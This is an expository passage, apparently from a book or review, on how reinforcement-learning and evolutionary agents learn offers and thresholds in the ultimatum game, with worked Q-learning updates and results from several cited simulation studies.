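When a responder refuses an offer of 0.1, the responder loses 0.1 and the proposer loses 0.9. Under the Roth–Erev rule, a responder who accepts such an offer adds 1 to the weight on a low threshold. A proposer who offers half and has it accepted adds 5 to the weight on that offer, while one whose offer of 0.1 is refused adds nothing. Proposers therefore move away from very low offers before responders have learned to accept them. Once low offers are rare, responders have few chances to learn to accept them, and can remain willing to refuse them for a long time. Gale and colleagues' noisy populations settle above the lowest offer for much the same reason.

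The rule also reinforces a responder's threshold for payoffs that the threshold did not help secure. A responder who demands half and receives half adds 5 to the weight on that threshold. A threshold of 0.2 would have earned as much, but only the threshold in use is reinforced. Among thresholds at or below the usual offer, the one a responder comes to favor therefore depends largely on which ones it happened to try early.

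### Where pairs of learners end up

To test the rule without human data, Roth and Erev paired learners with random starting weights and had each pair play in fixed roles for many thousands of rounds. The table shows, for each offer, the number of pairs out of 100 in which it was the most likely offer after 100,000 rounds.

| Most likely offer | Cutoff | Experimentation and forgetting |
|---|---|---|
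| 0.1 | 5 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 17 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.6 or more | 18 | 0 |

With the cutoff, the average offer is about 0.41, close to the human average, but the distribution across pairs is very different from that in a human population. Pairs settle on offers from 0.1 to 0.8, and as many proposers give away more than half as give exactly half. The rule does not favour an equal split. Early luck decides where a pair settles, and the middle of the range is where proposers best balance losing deals to untrained responders against giving too much away.

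Some pairs even got stuck at an outcome that wasn't an equilibrium. In one run the proposer always offered 0.4, though the responder would very probably have accepted 0.2. The proposer had stopped making lower offers early on, and the cutoff had removed them for good.

Experimentation without forgetting gave much the same results as the cutoff. With forgetting, offers kept falling, and in all five runs that Roth and Erev continued to a million rounds, the most likely offer ended at 0.1. So these learners do reach the self-interested prediction, but only after a very long time. Up to about 10,000 rounds, the three versions differed little.

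Roth and Erev argue that the period before this slow slide is the one that matters, because conditions rarely stay the same long enough for the rest to happen. In every annual labour market Roth had studied, circumstances changed substantially within 50 rounds. This is a good argument for people, but it carries less weight for software agents, which can easily play hundreds of thousands of rounds under fixed conditions.

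### The fit to human play

Roth and Erev then tried to reproduce the 1991 experiments in Jerusalem, Tokyo, Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, where each subject kept one role and met ten partners in turn. They simulated ten proposers and ten responders with changing partners, and based the starting weights on each country's first two rounds of play. The table gives averages from 100 simulations with experimentation and forgetting. Its last column shows the median round in which the learners' most common offer dropped from 50% to 40%.

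| Country | People's most common offer, round 10 | Learners' average offer, round 10 | Learners' average offer, round 1,000 | Drop from 50% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 40% | 45.1% | 40.5% | Round 4 |
| Japan | 40% and 45% | 48.4% | 44.7% | Round 627 |
| United States | 50% | 49.0% | 43.6% | Round 429 |
| Slovenia | 50% | 49.9% | 46.9% | After round 1,000 |

The learners reproduce the quick change in offers in Israel and the lack of change in the United States and Slovenia, but they lag behind people in Japan. Because the starting weights come from the data, the rule explains how offers change but not why people begin at half or refuse low offers. A model without learning would also have done well in two of the four countries. The estimates of how responders treat low offers rest on little data. Only 26 of the 232 offers in the first two rounds gave the responder 20% or less,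 and just one of those came from Slovenia.

The comparison with other games is more persuasive. The 1991 subjects also played a market game in which several buyers bid for a single object. If buyers are self-interested, competition should give the seller nearly everything. By the tenth round, about 40% to 70% of bids were at the highest possible price. Simulated buyers with the same learning rule chose that price 65% to 79% of the time by round 100, whatever their starting weights. In the Best Shot game, simulated first movers quickly learned to contribute nothing, as people did. All three games have very lopsided equilibria. The same rule reaches them quickly in these two games but very slowly in the ultimatum game, because proposers there can profit from low offers only after responders have learned to accept them. In the market game, a buyer who bids too little loses to a rival, so the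 price rises without the seller learning anything.

Van Schoor (2025) notes in *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game*, a doctoral dissertation at Stellenbosch University, that proposers in experiments drift towards the most profitable offers and responders adapt more slowly, both of which fit the learning rule. But David Cooper and Glenn Dutcher, who pooled data from many experiments, found that responders refuse very low offers slightly more often in later rounds. The rule can't explain this, because learning from money alone should on average make refusals less common.

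### From one learner's habits to the replicator equation

Reinforcement learning takes place within an individual and evolution across a population, but *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) showed that a simple learning rule leads to the replicator equation, which is also used to model evolution. The rule is a version of one from the 1950s by Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller, with payoffs between 0 and 1.

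Suppose a learner chooses action a with probability x and earns a payoff of u. It then raises the probability of a to x + u(1 − x), which closes a fraction u of the gap to 1. It multiplies the probability of every other action by 1 − u, so the probabilities still sum to 1.

The expected change in x has two parts. With probability x the learner chooses a, and x rises by u(1 − x). With probability x′ it chooses some other action, earns u′, and x falls by u′x. Adding these up gives:

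expected change = x·u(1 − x) − x·(sum of x′u′ over the other actions)

= x·[u − (xu + sum of x′u′ over the other actions)]

= x(u − ū)

The bracket in the second line contains ū, the learner's average payoff over all its actions. The last line is the replicator equation, except that x is one player's probability instead of a share of the population. If payoffs depend on the other player's choice, u is the expected payoff against that player's current probabilities.

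Individual rounds can differ widely from the average. Suppose a proposer is equally likely to offer 0.5 or 0.2, and the responder accepts the low offer half the time. Offering 0.5 earns 0.5 and offering 0.2 earns 0.4 on average, so the expected change in the probability of offering 0.5 is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.45), or 0.025. But in a single round, that probability rises to 0.75, falls to 0.1 or stays the same. Three deals at 0.5 in a row would raise it to 0.94, and the proposer would then rarely offer 0.2. Börgers and Sarin's result holds when each payoff changes the probabilities only slightly and these changes follow one another quickly, so that the random variation averages out.

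Under this rule, then, everything the replicator equation implies for the two-offer game applies to a pair of individual learners too.

Learning under the Roth–Erev rule follows nearly the same path. When a learner with total weight S earns u from an action, the action's probability x rises by u(1 − x)/(S + u), which is the Bush–Mosteller step divided by S + u. The learner therefore follows the replicator equation, but more slowly as its earnings accumulate. Proposers earn more, so their learning slows sooner, which reduces their speed advantage. A large difference in speed remains, because the proposer still loses far more than the responder when a low offer is refused.

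### Exploration works like noise

A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of each action's value and uses these estimates to choose its actions. When it has no states and places no value on the future, it updates only the estimate for the action it chose. After earning a payoff u, it moves that estimate a fraction α of the way towards u, where α is the learning rate.

The learner must also try actions that look inferior, since its estimates may be wrong. One common method makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the estimate and T, the "temperature", sets how much exploration takes place. At a high temperature the learner chooses almost at random, and near zero it nearly always picks the highest estimate. If all the estimates update at the same pace, calculus turns this rule into an equation for the probability x of an action:

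dx/dt = (α/T)·x(u − ū) − α·x(ln x − L)

Here L is the average of the logarithms of the action probabilities, weighted by those probabilities. The first term is the replicator equation multiplied by α/T. The second comes from exploration, which lowers the probability of common actions and raises that of rare ones, so by itself it would make all actions equally likely. Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, identified this correspondence, in which the learner's exploitation of what it knows acts as selection and its exploration acts as mutation. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) review later work on such equations, and Bauer, West and colleagues, in *Mutation-bias learning*, seek a rigorous link between learning by several agents and equations that combine replication with mutation.

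If proposers can offer only 0.5 or 0.2, exploration keeps responders' probability of accepting 0.2 near one half, as noise does in Gale and colleagues' model. That is too low for proposers to earn more by offering 0.2 than by offering 0.5.

Gale and colleagues needed responders to be much noisier than proposers for equal splits to persist. Learners can sustain equal splits with the same temperature in both roles, because this kind of exploration makes mistakes rarer when they lose more payoff. At a temperature of 0.01, solving the equations for both roles gives a stable state in which proposers offer half more than 99.9% of the time, while responders would accept a low offer about half the time. At 0.02 that state disappears, because proposers try the low offer often enough to teach responders to take it. The state with low offers is stable at both temperatures, and learners who start near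 it stay there. In a game with two possible offers, exploration can therefore preserve an equal split, within limits, but it doesn't lead learners towards one.

### How large a gap in speed is plausible?

The noise explanation depends on proposers adapting faster than responders, and van Schoor asks whether the required difference in speed makes sense for individual people. In the dissertation's imitation model, a player reconsiders its strategy at random moments and copies someone in the same role, with a higher chance of copying those who earn more. This process gives the standard replicator equation only if players reconsider at a rate proportional to the average payoff in their role.

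Under that condition, proposers already revise their strategies more often than responders, even with identical settings. When the usual offer is 9 out of 40, as in several of Gale and colleagues' results, proposers earn more than three times as much as responders and so revise more than three times as often. Gale and colleagues also made responders noisier. A tenfold difference in noise has the same effect at equilibrium as a tenfold difference in the strength of selection. Combined with the difference in payoffs, this would make individual proposers revise more than thirty times as often as responders, which van Schoor suggests may be too much.

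A version of the replicator equation that divides by the average payoff removes the built-in advantage. With equal noise in both roles, the usual offer then ends at 2 out of 40 instead of 7.

Reinforcement learning better justifies the smaller of these gaps. Under the Bush–Mosteller rule, a payoff three times as large changes a probability three times as much, so proposers learn faster with no extra assumption. Van Schoor also cites ultimatum experiments in which people learned faster when the stakes were higher. The additional tenfold difference is harder to defend. A difference in noise would arise by itself if agents explored less when mistakes lose more payoff, but nobody has shown that people explore in quite this way.

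Chance can also lower offers in smaller populations. Van Schoor simulated the imitation model with different numbers of players and offers out of 40. When noise was equal in both roles and there were a million or more players in each, the usual offer settled at 7, as the equations predict. With 100,000 it eventually slipped to 6, and with 1,000 it had fallen to 2 by the end of the run. When responders had ten times the noise of proposers, 100,000 players in each role were enough to keep offers at 9. With 1,000 they still fell to 2, and with 520 they eventually reached 1.

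Offers fall because responders' thresholds are under so little pressure that they shift by chance. Occasionally too few responders insist on the current offer, so proposers offer less and the population moves to a lower offer. Van Schoor never saw a population of 520 move back up. Forgetting has a comparable effect on the Roth–Erev learners. It keeps each new payoff influential, so a responder's threshold never quite settles and offers eventually fall to the lowest level. Learners without forgetting sustain higher offers mainly because they have nearly stopped learning.

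### Agents that act on their best estimate

All these arguments assume that agents learn less from a small payoff than from a large one. Zhong, Wu and Kimbrough (2002), in *Cooperative Agent Systems*, used agents for which this is barely true. Each agent tracked the average payoff it had received from each action, usually chose the action with the highest average, and occasionally picked another at random. The responder saw the offer first and kept separate averages for accepting and refusing each possible amount.

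With a sum of 63 and no memory of earlier rounds, every run converged on an offer below 10. In one run, the responder refused offers of 19, 6 and 1 in the first three rounds and then accepted 37, but by round 500 the proposer was offering 3. Results were similar with sums of up to 1,023, given more rounds. Refusing always earns zero, so once the responder has accepted an offer of 3, it keeps accepting that offer except when exploring. The small size of the gain no longer slows its learning. Whether memoryless learners make substantial offers therefore depends on how the learning rule treats small payoffs, as well as on the game.

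Zhong and colleagues also paired a learning proposer with responders that had fixed thresholds. When the responder required at least 40 out of 100, the proposer learned to offer 40, and when the threshold changed every few thousand rounds, the offer followed. Against a threshold that cycled through 40, 50 and 60, the proposer settled on 60. This is the best a player can do without memory, because offering 60 leaves the proposer 40 every round, while offering 50 leaves it 50 in two rounds out of three and offering 40 leaves it 60 in only one.

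When both agents learned and could remember the previous round, offers and thresholds settled at 55 or 56 out of 100 within 2,000 rounds. Zhong and colleagues left open why the figure wasn't 50, but their design partly explains why it was so high. After accepting an offer, the responder automatically made that offer its new threshold and refused if the proposer then offered less, so the agents did not have to discover that refusing could be useful.

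### Continuous offers on a network

De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2008), in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, let agents choose any amount between 0 and 10 rather than from a short list. Each agent used one number as both its offer and the least it would accept. In each game it tried both that number and a random value drawn from a bell curve centred on it. If the random value earned more, the number moved towards it. If neither produced a deal, a built-in correction made proposers offer more and responders demand less.

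The agents played only with their neighbours on a scale-free network, in which most agents have few links and a small number have very many. To stand in for human players, some agents never learned and always offered and demanded 4.5. Half of the learners started near 4.5 and half near zero. In some simulations, an agent could drop a neighbour who offered less than it demanded and link to one of that neighbour's neighbours instead. The bigger the shortfall, the more likely it was to do so.

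Without the fixed agents, learners converged on an offer of about 0.01 out of 10, with or without the option to change neighbours. De Jong and colleagues attribute this to their learning rule, under which two agents adjusting to each other tend to lower each other's offers. This suggests the result depends heavily on the algorithm, since the learners gained nothing by lowering their offers together. They took both roles equally often, so any number they all shared would have earned them 5 per game on average.

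The fixed agents changed the outcome, mostly when the network could change too:

| Share of fixed agents (population of 200) | Average strategy, fixed links | Average strategy, changing links |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 2.64 | 4.45 |
| 50% | 4.17 | 4.47 |
| 80% | 4.47 | 4.49 |

With 30% fixed agents, changing links also raised the share of games that ended in a deal from 57% to 87% and cut the number of games each agent needed from about 2,800 to 540. Learners reconnected to agents who offered more, which brought them into contact with the fixed agents, some of whom became hubs. In a population of 100, ten fixed agents were enough to bring the learners close to 4.5. Results were similar in populations of up to 10,000.

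Two mechanisms that promote cooperation in simpler games did not help here. Spreading news of agents' past offers made no significant difference, mainly because little of it concerned an agent's own neighbours. Allowing agents to decline to play made matters worse, since they avoided the partners they most needed to learn from. In the successful simulations, the learners acquired a convention that stubborn agents had imposed. If those agents had insisted on 2, the learners would presumably have settled on 2 instead.

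### Proposals to a group

*Learning to be Fair in Multiplayer Ultimatum Games* (Santos et al., 2016) applied the Roth–Erev rule to an ultimatum game with several responders. In a group of N players, the proposer offers a total share p to the other N − 1, each of whom votes to accept if p is at least their threshold. If at least M of them accept, the proposer keeps 1 − p and the responders divide p equally. Otherwise nobody gets anything. With two players and M = 1, this is the ordinary ultimatum game. Fifty learners met in random groups, each holding one weight for every combination of offer and threshold.

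In larger groups, average thresholds rose towards 0.5. Santos and colleagues attribute this to the same difference in learning speed. An offer of 0.5 to nine responders gives each of them 0.056, so they have little reason to learn to accept less, while the proposer still stands to gain half the total. The thresholds approach 0.5 because a player who has learned nothing is equally likely to pick any threshold between 0 and 1, which makes its average threshold 0.5.

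Proposers in larger groups offered less when a single acceptance was enough, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who will accept a low offer. They offered more when all responders had to agree. If nine untrained responders have random thresholds, the most profitable offer is about 0.23 when one acceptance is enough and 0.9 when the vote must be unanimous, compared with 0.5 in the two-player game.

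In a group of ten, an offer of 0.9 to the nine responders leaves every player with a tenth, while an offer of half leaves the proposer with nine times as much as anyone else. An even two-way split is therefore a poor benchmark for equality in groups, and Santos and colleagues' finding that stricter voting brings fairer offers is sounder than any comparison with it. The learners, who have no interest in equality, offer more as proposers because a strict vote lets any one responder block the deal, which gives the slow-learning responders far more influence over which offers are profitable.

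## Q-learning agents in the repeated game: the model and its results

Most of the learners described so far treat every round alike and respond only to their latest payoff. Zheng and colleagues' agents remember the previous round and take future payoffs into account. Each pair played together for a hundred million rounds. When the agents forgot past payoffs slowly and gave future ones a lot of weight, most pairs ended up splitting the sum evenly, although nothing in the agents' design refers to fairness.

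The agents use Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge. The simplified version in the previous section keeps one estimate per action and moves it towards each new payoff. The full algorithm keeps a separate estimate for every combination of situation and action, and counts the value of the next situation as well as the payoff. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that a single learner's estimates converge on the true values if its environment doesn't change, it keeps trying every action in every situation, and its learning rate shrinks suitably over time. The proof doesn't cover two learners that keep changing each other's environment, so researchers run simulations to find out how such pairs end up behaving.

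### The agents and their tables

The two agents alternate as proposer and responder, and choose their offers and thresholds independently. Both pick from the same three amounts: a low l, an even 0.5, and a high h. The main simulations set l at 0.3 and h at 0.8, as in the earlier payoff table.

The state is the offer and the threshold from the previous round, so there are nine states. In the state (0.3, 0.5), for example, the last proposer offered 0.3, the last responder demanded at least 0.5, and neither earned anything.

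Each agent has two Q-tables, one for proposing and one for responding. Each table has a row for each state and a column for each of the three actions, which makes 27 entries per table and 54 per agent. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total payoff from taking action a in state s, with later payoffs discounted.

A run goes like this:

1. Fill every table with random numbers between 0 and 1, and pick a random starting state.
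2. Each agent finds the row for the current state in the table for its current role. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the largest entry, and with probability ε it picks one of the three actions at random.
3. Each agent receives its payoff, which is zero for both if the offer is below the threshold.
4. The offer and threshold become the new state, and each agent updates the one entry it has just used.
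5. The agents swap roles and return to step 2.

With the exploration rate ε at 0.01, an agent chooses at random about once in 100 rounds. A third of those random choices match the action it estimates to be best, so it deviates from that action about once in 150 rounds.

### One update, worked through

The update in step 4 is:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + γ × (largest entry for the new state s′)]

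Here π is the payoff from the round, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. The bracketed term is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to the payoff just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The rule always uses the largest Q-value for the next state, even if the agent then explores and takes a different action.

Suppose α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the settings Zheng and colleagues use most. In the last round the responder accepted an offer of 0.3, so the state is (0.3, 0.3). The proposer's table includes these two rows:

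| State | Offer 0.3 | Offer 0.5 | Offer 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 4.0 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| (0.3, 0.5) | 3.5 | 4.2 | 1.0 |

The proposer offers 0.3, since 4.0 is the largest entry in the first row. This time the responder demands half. There is no deal, the proposer earns nothing, and the new state is (0.3, 0.5), whose largest entry is 4.2. The entry for the low offer becomes:

0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 4.2) = 3.6 + 0.378 = 3.978

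If the responder had accepted, the state would have stayed the same and the entry would have risen to 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × (0.7 + 0.9 × 4.0) = 4.03.

One refusal isn't enough to change the proposer's mind, because 3.978 is still more than the 3.9 for offering half. If the other entries stayed the same, the proposer would switch after six such refusals. With α at 0.9, a single refusal would cut the entry to 3.802, and the proposer would switch at once. Raising α therefore makes an agent's choices depend more on the latest round, and almost entirely on it when α is large.

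A payoff ten rounds away counts for about 35% of its face value when γ is 0.9, whereas a payoff only two rounds away counts for 1% when γ is 0.1.

### Looking ahead when roles alternate

Zheng and colleagues don't specify which table the largest entry for the new state comes from, so anyone rebuilding the model has to choose. An agent that proposes in one round responds in the next, so the entry could come from the table for the role it has just played or the role it is about to play.

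In the example, suppose the largest entry in the agent's responder table for the state (0.3, 0.5) is 4.6. If the update used that table, the estimate for the low offer would rise to 3.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 4.6 = 4.014, even though the offer was refused and the agent earned nothing.

The choice also changes how much the agents stand to gain from an even split. If a pair repeats the same split forever with γ at 0.9, the entries for that split approach these values:

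| Table that supplies the next-round value | Proposer's entry, low split | Responder's entry, low split | Either entry, even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The role just played | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| The role coming next | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

In the top row, a responder's estimate is two points higher for an even split than for a low one. In the bottom row, it is only 0.1 higher, because the estimate includes the 0.7 that the agent itself will keep next time.

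The evidence favours the top row. In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues calculate a proposer's long-run estimates by dividing the payoff from proposing by 1 − γ, which gives the 7 and the 5. They also found much the same behaviour when roles were fixed, and an agent with a fixed role needs only one table. Readers can confirm this in the code they published on GitHub.

If the simulations do work this way, the alternating agents aren't quite maximising their own long-run payoff. Agents who take turns earn as much over time from low splits as from even ones, but the values in each table are calculated as if the agent never changed roles. The responder's table therefore shows a large loss that the agent as a whole doesn't suffer. With fixed roles, a responder who settles for 0.3 does earn less permanently, so the fixed-role version is a better test of whether pursuing one's own payoff leads to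 even splits.

Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) give pseudo-code for that version in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*. Their study is mainly about agents with an extra reward for equal payoffs, but without that reward the algorithm is the one described here. Each run needs new random tables, but the pseudo-code fills them before the loop over independent runs, so a programmer who followed it literally would carry one pair's learned values over into the next run.

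A smaller puzzle is how Zheng and colleagues count the shares of each offer and threshold. They define the share of an offer as the number of agents making it divided by the population size, which is two. Only one agent proposes in any round, so the share cannot exceed a half, yet their plotted shares approach 1. They presumably divide by the number of agents in each role.

### Which learning settings lead to even splits

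For each combination of α and γ, Zheng and colleagues ran 100 pairs with ε at 0.01. They discarded the first 100 million rounds and averaged the agents' choices over the next 1,000.

When α was small and γ was large, nearly all proposers offered half and nearly all responders demanded half. When α was large or γ was small, agents mostly used the low strategy. Across all settings, agents almost never used the high strategy in either role, except that proposers sometimes offered 0.8 when α was large and γ was small.

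Zheng and colleagues looked more closely at four settings, with 500 pairs in each:

| Learning rate α | Discount factor γ | Where play settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly even splits, otherwise the low strategy |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | The low strategy |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | A shifting mix of even splits, the low strategy, and offers of half to responders who would take 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Responders who accept anything, facing proposers who move among all three offers |

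Agents can also depart from fair play without adopting the low strategy. When α is 0.9, proposers often fail to exploit responders who would accept very little. With γ also at 0.9, about 47% of rounds with a low offer and a low threshold were followed by a round in which the proposer offered half and the responder's threshold stayed low. At this α, proposers forget too quickly to learn reliably which offer earns the most.

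The caption for these four cases gives ε as 0.1, ten times the rate in the main simulations. If that is right, the pairs settle into recognisable patterns even though at least one agent departs from the action it estimates to be best in about 13% of rounds. The value may be a mistake, so anyone trying to reproduce the diagrams may need to run both.

Two further settings show that a small α is not enough to make nearly all play fair. At α = 0.2 and γ = 0.96, nearly all play was fair. At α = 0.12 and γ = 0.6, where past payoffs fade more slowly but future ones count for much less, fair play and the low strategy were about equally common.

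Q-learners also cooperate and trust each other in the same range of settings, according to the 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues. In the trust game, one player decides whether to hand over money, which is then multiplied, and the other decides whether to return any of it. Pairs who took turns in the two roles learned to trust and to repay when α was small and γ was large. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Learners with a small α kept cooperating at a moderate rate in this game even when they were short-sighted. Short-sighted learners in the ultimatum game do not keep a comparable share of even splits, which suggests that fair division there depends more heavily on weighing later rounds.

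The shares are averages over many pairs and reveal little about any one pair. In what Zheng and colleagues call "branching", each pair settles early on either even splits or the low strategy, and exploration rarely dislodges it afterwards. An average of 80% fair play therefore means that roughly 80 pairs in 100 split evenly nearly all the time and the other 20 hardly ever do. With a sample of 100 pairs, that average has a standard error of four percentage points.

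The agents take far more rounds to settle than the ten that people played in Alvin Roth's four-city experiment. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, pairs needed about 60,000 rounds before nearly every round ended in a deal. The balance between fair and low pairs kept shifting for about two million rounds and was stable by 23 million.

### How the low option changes the result

Zheng and colleagues then fixed α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9 and varied the amounts on offer. The value of l made a large difference. The table shows the approximate share of fair play for four values of l and the average offer those shares imply.

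| Low option l | Fair play | Low strategy | Implied average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly all | Almost none | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 20% | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 15% | 0.47 |
| 0.45 | About half | About half | 0.48 |

The row for 0.3 comes from Zhang and colleagues, who belong to the same research group and give 85% as the benchmark for agents rewarded only with their own payoff. Both this figure and the 80% at 0.25 are approximate, and chance alone could produce a gap of about this size with 100 pairs, which may explain why the two look inconsistent.

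Low offers survive more often as l rises, but the average offer hardly changes because low offers become common only when l is already close to half. All four averages lie between 0.45 and 0.50, within the 40% to 50% range where most people's offers fall. Individual pairs can settle far from these averages, though. With l at 0.25, most pairs settle on 0.5 and the rest on 0.25.

The high option had almost no effect. Fewer than 5% of agents offered or demanded it at any value of h. The low strategy became slightly more common as h fell towards 0.6, but Zheng and colleagues don't emphasize this trend.

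They also read these curves as acceptance rates, and conclude that responders tend to accept offers between 45% and 50% and refuse offers below 20% with a probability of 80%. This resembles what people do, but the simulation records the thresholds that responders choose, so the 80% is the share of responders who would refuse such an offer if they received one. In a settled pair whose responder demands half, the proposer makes a low offer only when exploring. Each simulated agent also only ever meets one low amount, so the curve compares different responders who learned with different possible offers, whereas experimenters can offer the same person 10%, 20% and 40%.

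When Zheng and colleagues repeated the search over α and γ with l at 0.4 and h at 0.6, the region of fair play shrank. Agents needed a smaller α and a larger γ to reach even splits, and the low strategy covered more of the remaining space. High offers also became more common among proposers with a large α, since they give up only 0.1 more by offering 0.6 than by offering half.

However, the middle option was an even split (0.5) in every simulation, so we cannot tell from the results whether the agents tend towards equality or towards the middle of three amounts. Nothing in the learning rule refers to one half, so there is reason to suspect that the agents would settle just as readily on 0.4 if the menu were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Running the model with an uneven middle option would be an easy way to test this.

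### Other roles and a line of fifty agents

The results did not require alternating roles. Zheng and colleagues repeated the simulations with roles drawn at random each round and with fixed roles. In both versions the share of fair play fell as l rose, much as before, and h mattered only when it was small. The fixed-role result is more valuable because it removes the doubt about which table supplies the next-round value, and because one agent has a permanent advantage that taking turns cannot even out. Responders still came to demand half in most pairs.

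Zheng and colleagues also placed 50 agents in a line, each playing with its two nearest neighbours and keeping a separate Q-table for each. With l at 0.3, h at 0.8 and the usual learning settings, agents ended up using the fair strategy more than 80% of the time, averaged over 100 runs, and the low strategy otherwise.

This mainly adds a larger sample to the two-player result. If each table's state covers only the last round with that neighbour, nothing an agent learns from one neighbour affects how it treats the other. Each agent has two neighbours, so the line must close into a ring of 50 links, and each link is then a separate two-player game. Agreement with the two-player result therefore follows from the design. A hundred runs of 50 links make 5,000 pairs, which brings the standard error on a share of 80% down to about half a percentage point.

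A harder test would give each agent a single set of tables for all its partners. A responder that refused one neighbour's low offer might then face a different neighbour in the next round, and its refusal would raise someone else's income, which cannot happen with separate tables.

Zheng and colleagues also did not vary what the agents remember. Both agents always know the last offer and the last threshold, whereas a proposer in a laboratory usually sees only whether the responder accepted. The group's review reports that in the prisoner's dilemma, changing the information available to two Q-learners changes the dynamics considerably, especially when one knows more than the other. In the ultimatum game, a natural variant would replace the threshold in the state with a record of whether the last offer succeeded. This would cut the number of states from nine to six, and the proposer would have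 to infer the responder's threshold.

### Learners that raise and lower their offers

In *Q-learning promotes the evolution of fairness and generosity in the ultimatum game*, Wu, Shen, Wang and Wan (2025) replaced the fixed menu with actions that raise, lower or keep an agent's current offer and acceptance threshold. The agents sit on a two-dimensional lattice, and two sensitivity factors control the size of the adjustments. According to the 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues, fairness was higher when the two factors were unequal and, as in the three-option game, generally higher when agents gave weight to both past experience and future payoffs.

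Wu and colleagues also found that their learners reached a higher level of fairness than imitators did. This comparison is closer to a direct test of learning against imitation than anything in the two-player simulations, where there is nobody to imitate. The review gives no figure for the gap, but its size must depend on the choices available to the imitators. Szolnoki and colleagues found that imitators on a grid come close to even splits only when the grid is fine, so learners have plenty of room to be fairer than imitators on a coarse grid but almost none on a fine one.

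An agent that can only adjust its strategy in small steps can't choose half directly, so a move towards half tells us more here than in the three-option game. The finding about sensitivity factors is harder to interpret because the review doesn't specify what each factor controls. If one controls upward adjustments and the other downward ones, an imbalance would push offers or thresholds in one direction whatever the agents earned. If one controls offers and the other thresholds, an imbalance means that one side of the bargain adapts faster, much as in the noisy populations of Gale and colleagues.

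### Finer menus and neural networks

Zheng and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is its small set of actions and states, since real offers can take any value. They suggest deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network instead of a table to estimate the value of each action.

A table quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible amounts grows. If both agents choose from 11 amounts, each table has 121 states and 1,331 entries. With 101 amounts, enough to divide the sum into hundredths, each table has just over a million entries. In a run of 100 million rounds, an agent proposes 50 million times and, with ε at 0.01, explores in about 500,000 of those proposals. That is fewer than one exploratory choice for every two entries, so most of the table would keep its random starting values. A network can avoid this by treating similar offers alike, so that experience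 with an offer of 0.44 informs its estimate for 0.45.

It is hard to predict what learners with more closely spaced options would do, because the existing evidence is mixed. When l was 0.45, about half the pairs stayed there instead of moving up to an even split. With several options between 0.3 and 0.5, pairs would have more points at which to settle, and many might stop a little below half. By contrast, the pairs with memory that Zhong and colleagues simulated settled slightly above half, though a built-in rule pushed responders' demands upwards.

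Without fixed agents, the continuous offers in de Jong and colleagues' simulations fell to almost nothing, but those learners had no memory and no concern for later rounds. Wu and colleagues' agents come closest to filling the gap, since they combine Q-learning with offers that can change gradually. The 2026 review bases its account of fairness on that study and the three-option one, both of which used Q-tables rather than neural networks.

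## How responders learn to hold out for half

A self-interested responder loses 0.3 whenever it refuses an offer of 0.3, yet most of the far-sighted responders in Zheng and colleagues' simulations ended up demanding half. Pairs first learned to agree reliably. Each pair then settled into either an even split or a low offer that the responder accepted.

Unless stated otherwise, α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and the possible amounts are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Names give the offer first, so half–low is an offer of half to a responder who would have accepted 0.3, and low–half is an offer of 0.3 that the responder refuses. The calculations assume fixed roles. As before, a low split repeated forever is worth 7 to the proposer and 3 to the responder, and an even split is worth 5 to each.

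### Failed combinations disappear first

An agent's estimates start between 0 and 1, and each time a combination fails, the estimates that led to it drop by 1%. An agent whose best estimate is 0.9 and whose next best is 0.6 switches after 41 failures in a row.

A deal has the opposite effect. Each repeated deal closes 1% of the gap between an estimate and its settled value, so if the estimate for an offer of half starts at 0.5, it passes 1 after 12 deals. By then it exceeds every estimate the agent has never updated, and only exploration will make the agent try anything else.

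In the simulations, thresholds of 0.8 died out first, because responders who demanded that much refused most offers and earned the least. Offers of 0.8 were always accepted but left the proposer only 0.2, so proposers did better by offering less once few responders demanded 0.8. The combination of a low offer and a threshold of half (low–half) also disappeared because it never produces a deal. High–high does produce one, and it was among the combinations that tended to repeat during the first 12,000 rounds, but it disappeared too. By round 60,000 only low–low, half–half and half–low remained.

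This took far longer than 41 rounds because each agent keeps separate estimates for each of the nine states and revises a working habit only through exploration. With ε at 0.01, it explores any particular alternative about once in 300 rounds, and each trial moves the estimate only a tenth of the way to its new value.

High offers survive this phase longer if the high option h is close to 0.6. A responder accepts a high offer whatever its threshold, and Zheng and colleagues argue that this encourages low thresholds, which lead to low–low. That would explain why the low strategy becomes slightly more common as h falls.

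### Three combinations become two

A responder in half–low earns 0.5 and would earn the same that round by demanding half, yet nearly all responders came to prefer the low threshold in this state. Keeping the low threshold returns the pair to the same state, so the agent updates the same entry round after round and that entry climbs towards 5. The entry for demanding half changes only when the agent explores it, so it lags behind.

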